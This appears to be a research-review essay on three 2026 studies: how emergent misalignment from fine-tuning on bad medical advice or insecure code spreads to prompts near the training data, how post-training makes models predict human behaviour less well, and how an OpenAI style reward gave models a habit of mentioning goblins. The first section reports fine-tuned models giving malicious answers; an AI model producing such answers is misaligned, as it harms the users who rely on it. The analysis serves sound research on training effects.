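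### Predicting where the harm spreads

Training on harmful examples spreads malice only patchily. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 32B, after training on bad medical advice, gave coherent but misaligned answers to a standard set of questions only 4.5 per cent of the time. If each harmful example doubled the odds of malice, a few thousand would make a model malicious nearly everywhere.

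They showed that the pattern is partly predictable. They took 822 real user prompts to which a harmful answer was possible, and ran them through a model before the harmful fine-tuning. For each prompt they recorded the activity in one of the middle layers, as a list of numbers **v**, and compared it with the average **c** for the prompts in the harmful dataset:

distance = 1 − cos(**v**, **c**)

Another language model scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evil score of its answer averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

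Li and colleagues calculated that figure after sorting the prompts by distance and averaging the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the noise. If the relationship is linear and the noise independent, this averaging would strengthen a correlation of only about −0.22 across single prompts to −0.72. Distance would then account for about 5 per cent of the variation between single prompts. They also report the result for the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. In the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself lead to worse answers, but the insecure-code data did not have this problem.

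There were exceptions. Adding random tokens to a prompt, or paraphrasing it, could greatly change how evil the answers were, and distance barely predicted the change, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction in the network's activity that the researchers fitted to the earlier results predicted it better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. When they measured straight-line distance instead of the angle, the correlation changed sign for a Gemma model trained on insecure code. The correlation was weaker in an extra test with the larger GPT-OSS-120B and the same kind of data, perhaps because that model rarely gave evil answers.

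The result shows that generalisation is predictable, but not that fine-tuning selects behaviours the pretrained model already had. Li and colleagues' "base models" are chat models that had already had alignment training, so we can't learn anything specific about pretraining from the distances. Answers to prompts similar to the training data would also change most if fine-tuning had taught the model an entirely new behaviour. To support selection, a study would have to show that the pretrained model could already produce the same harmful answers with some prompt, and that this predicted which ones appeared after fine-tuning.

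Li and colleagues go further and reject the persona explanation. When they instructed four models to be evil, distance predicted almost nothing on average (a correlation of −0.08), compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But results varied widely between models, and for OLMo the instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, as strong as the one from fine-tuning. Their argument is also only against a complete switch to an evil character, which Marks and colleagues do not claim happens. A mixture of characters that depends on context could produce the same pattern.

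Two other findings are harder for the persona account to explain. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. If the model has learned to play a dangerous doctor, it should be dangerous in either format, unless the rewriting makes the intent harder to recognise. Training on odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes emergent misalignment. Such tastes don't seem to be evidence of malice, though they might fit a sarcastic or contrary character. Developers can measure which of their users' prompts lie close to a new dataset before they train on it, and test those prompts first.

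### Better models of people, less human assistants

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison, whether the later training was for following instructions, reasoning or handling images. The study used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability that each model gave to what each participant actually did. The tuned models did worse even though a character selected from pretraining text might be expected to behave like a person, since that text is mostly human writing.

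Newer base models in the Qwen family predicted people better than older ones, but the gap between base and tuned versions also grew, from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. All of these are small effects by the usual convention.

If alignment training only sharpened the base model's preferences, the model's most likely answer would stay the same, and it would guess people's choices correctly just as often. Binz and colleagues found that tuned models guessed less accurately, so the ranking of answers must have changed, which counts against pure sharpening. The result is easier to reconcile with selection, because training could have selected an Assistant character unlike most participants, such as an expert who avoids common errors. In fact, the gap in accuracy was largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

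The growth of the gap is harder to explain by selection alone. It suggests that heavier post-training is moving assistants further from people, even as base models get better at predicting people. However, the study did not vary the training recipe, and successive Qwen generations differ in many ways.

Another result counts slightly against the persona account. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts changed its predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, even in base models. If a base model contains many characters, describing one should improve its predictions. These facts may reveal little about how a person behaves in an experiment, but the result was the same in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

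Later training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the same collection, predicted people's behaviour on new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did. Someone who wants to simulate people should therefore use a base model or fine-tune on human behaviour. Improving the pretraining text would help less if ordinary alignment training then undid the gain.

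### A habit traced to a reward

OpenAI has traced at least one odd trait of its models to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. It rose again with GPT-5.4, mostly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin".

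The company then compared answers from its RL runs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Some of these answers probably went into later SFT data, where OpenAI found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but used the words even more than GPT-5.4.

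This supports the objective view, since a higher reward made a rare habit common. Pretraining may still have played a role, because goblins must have appeared occasionally before the reward could reinforce them, and fantasy creatures suit a nerdy character. OpenAI did not report how often its base model used the words, or a training run that differed only in this reward, so the evidence is limited to the comparison of scores and the timing.

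OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Changing the pretraining text would have been a poor remedy, because a reward for playful metaphors could have made another word a habit.
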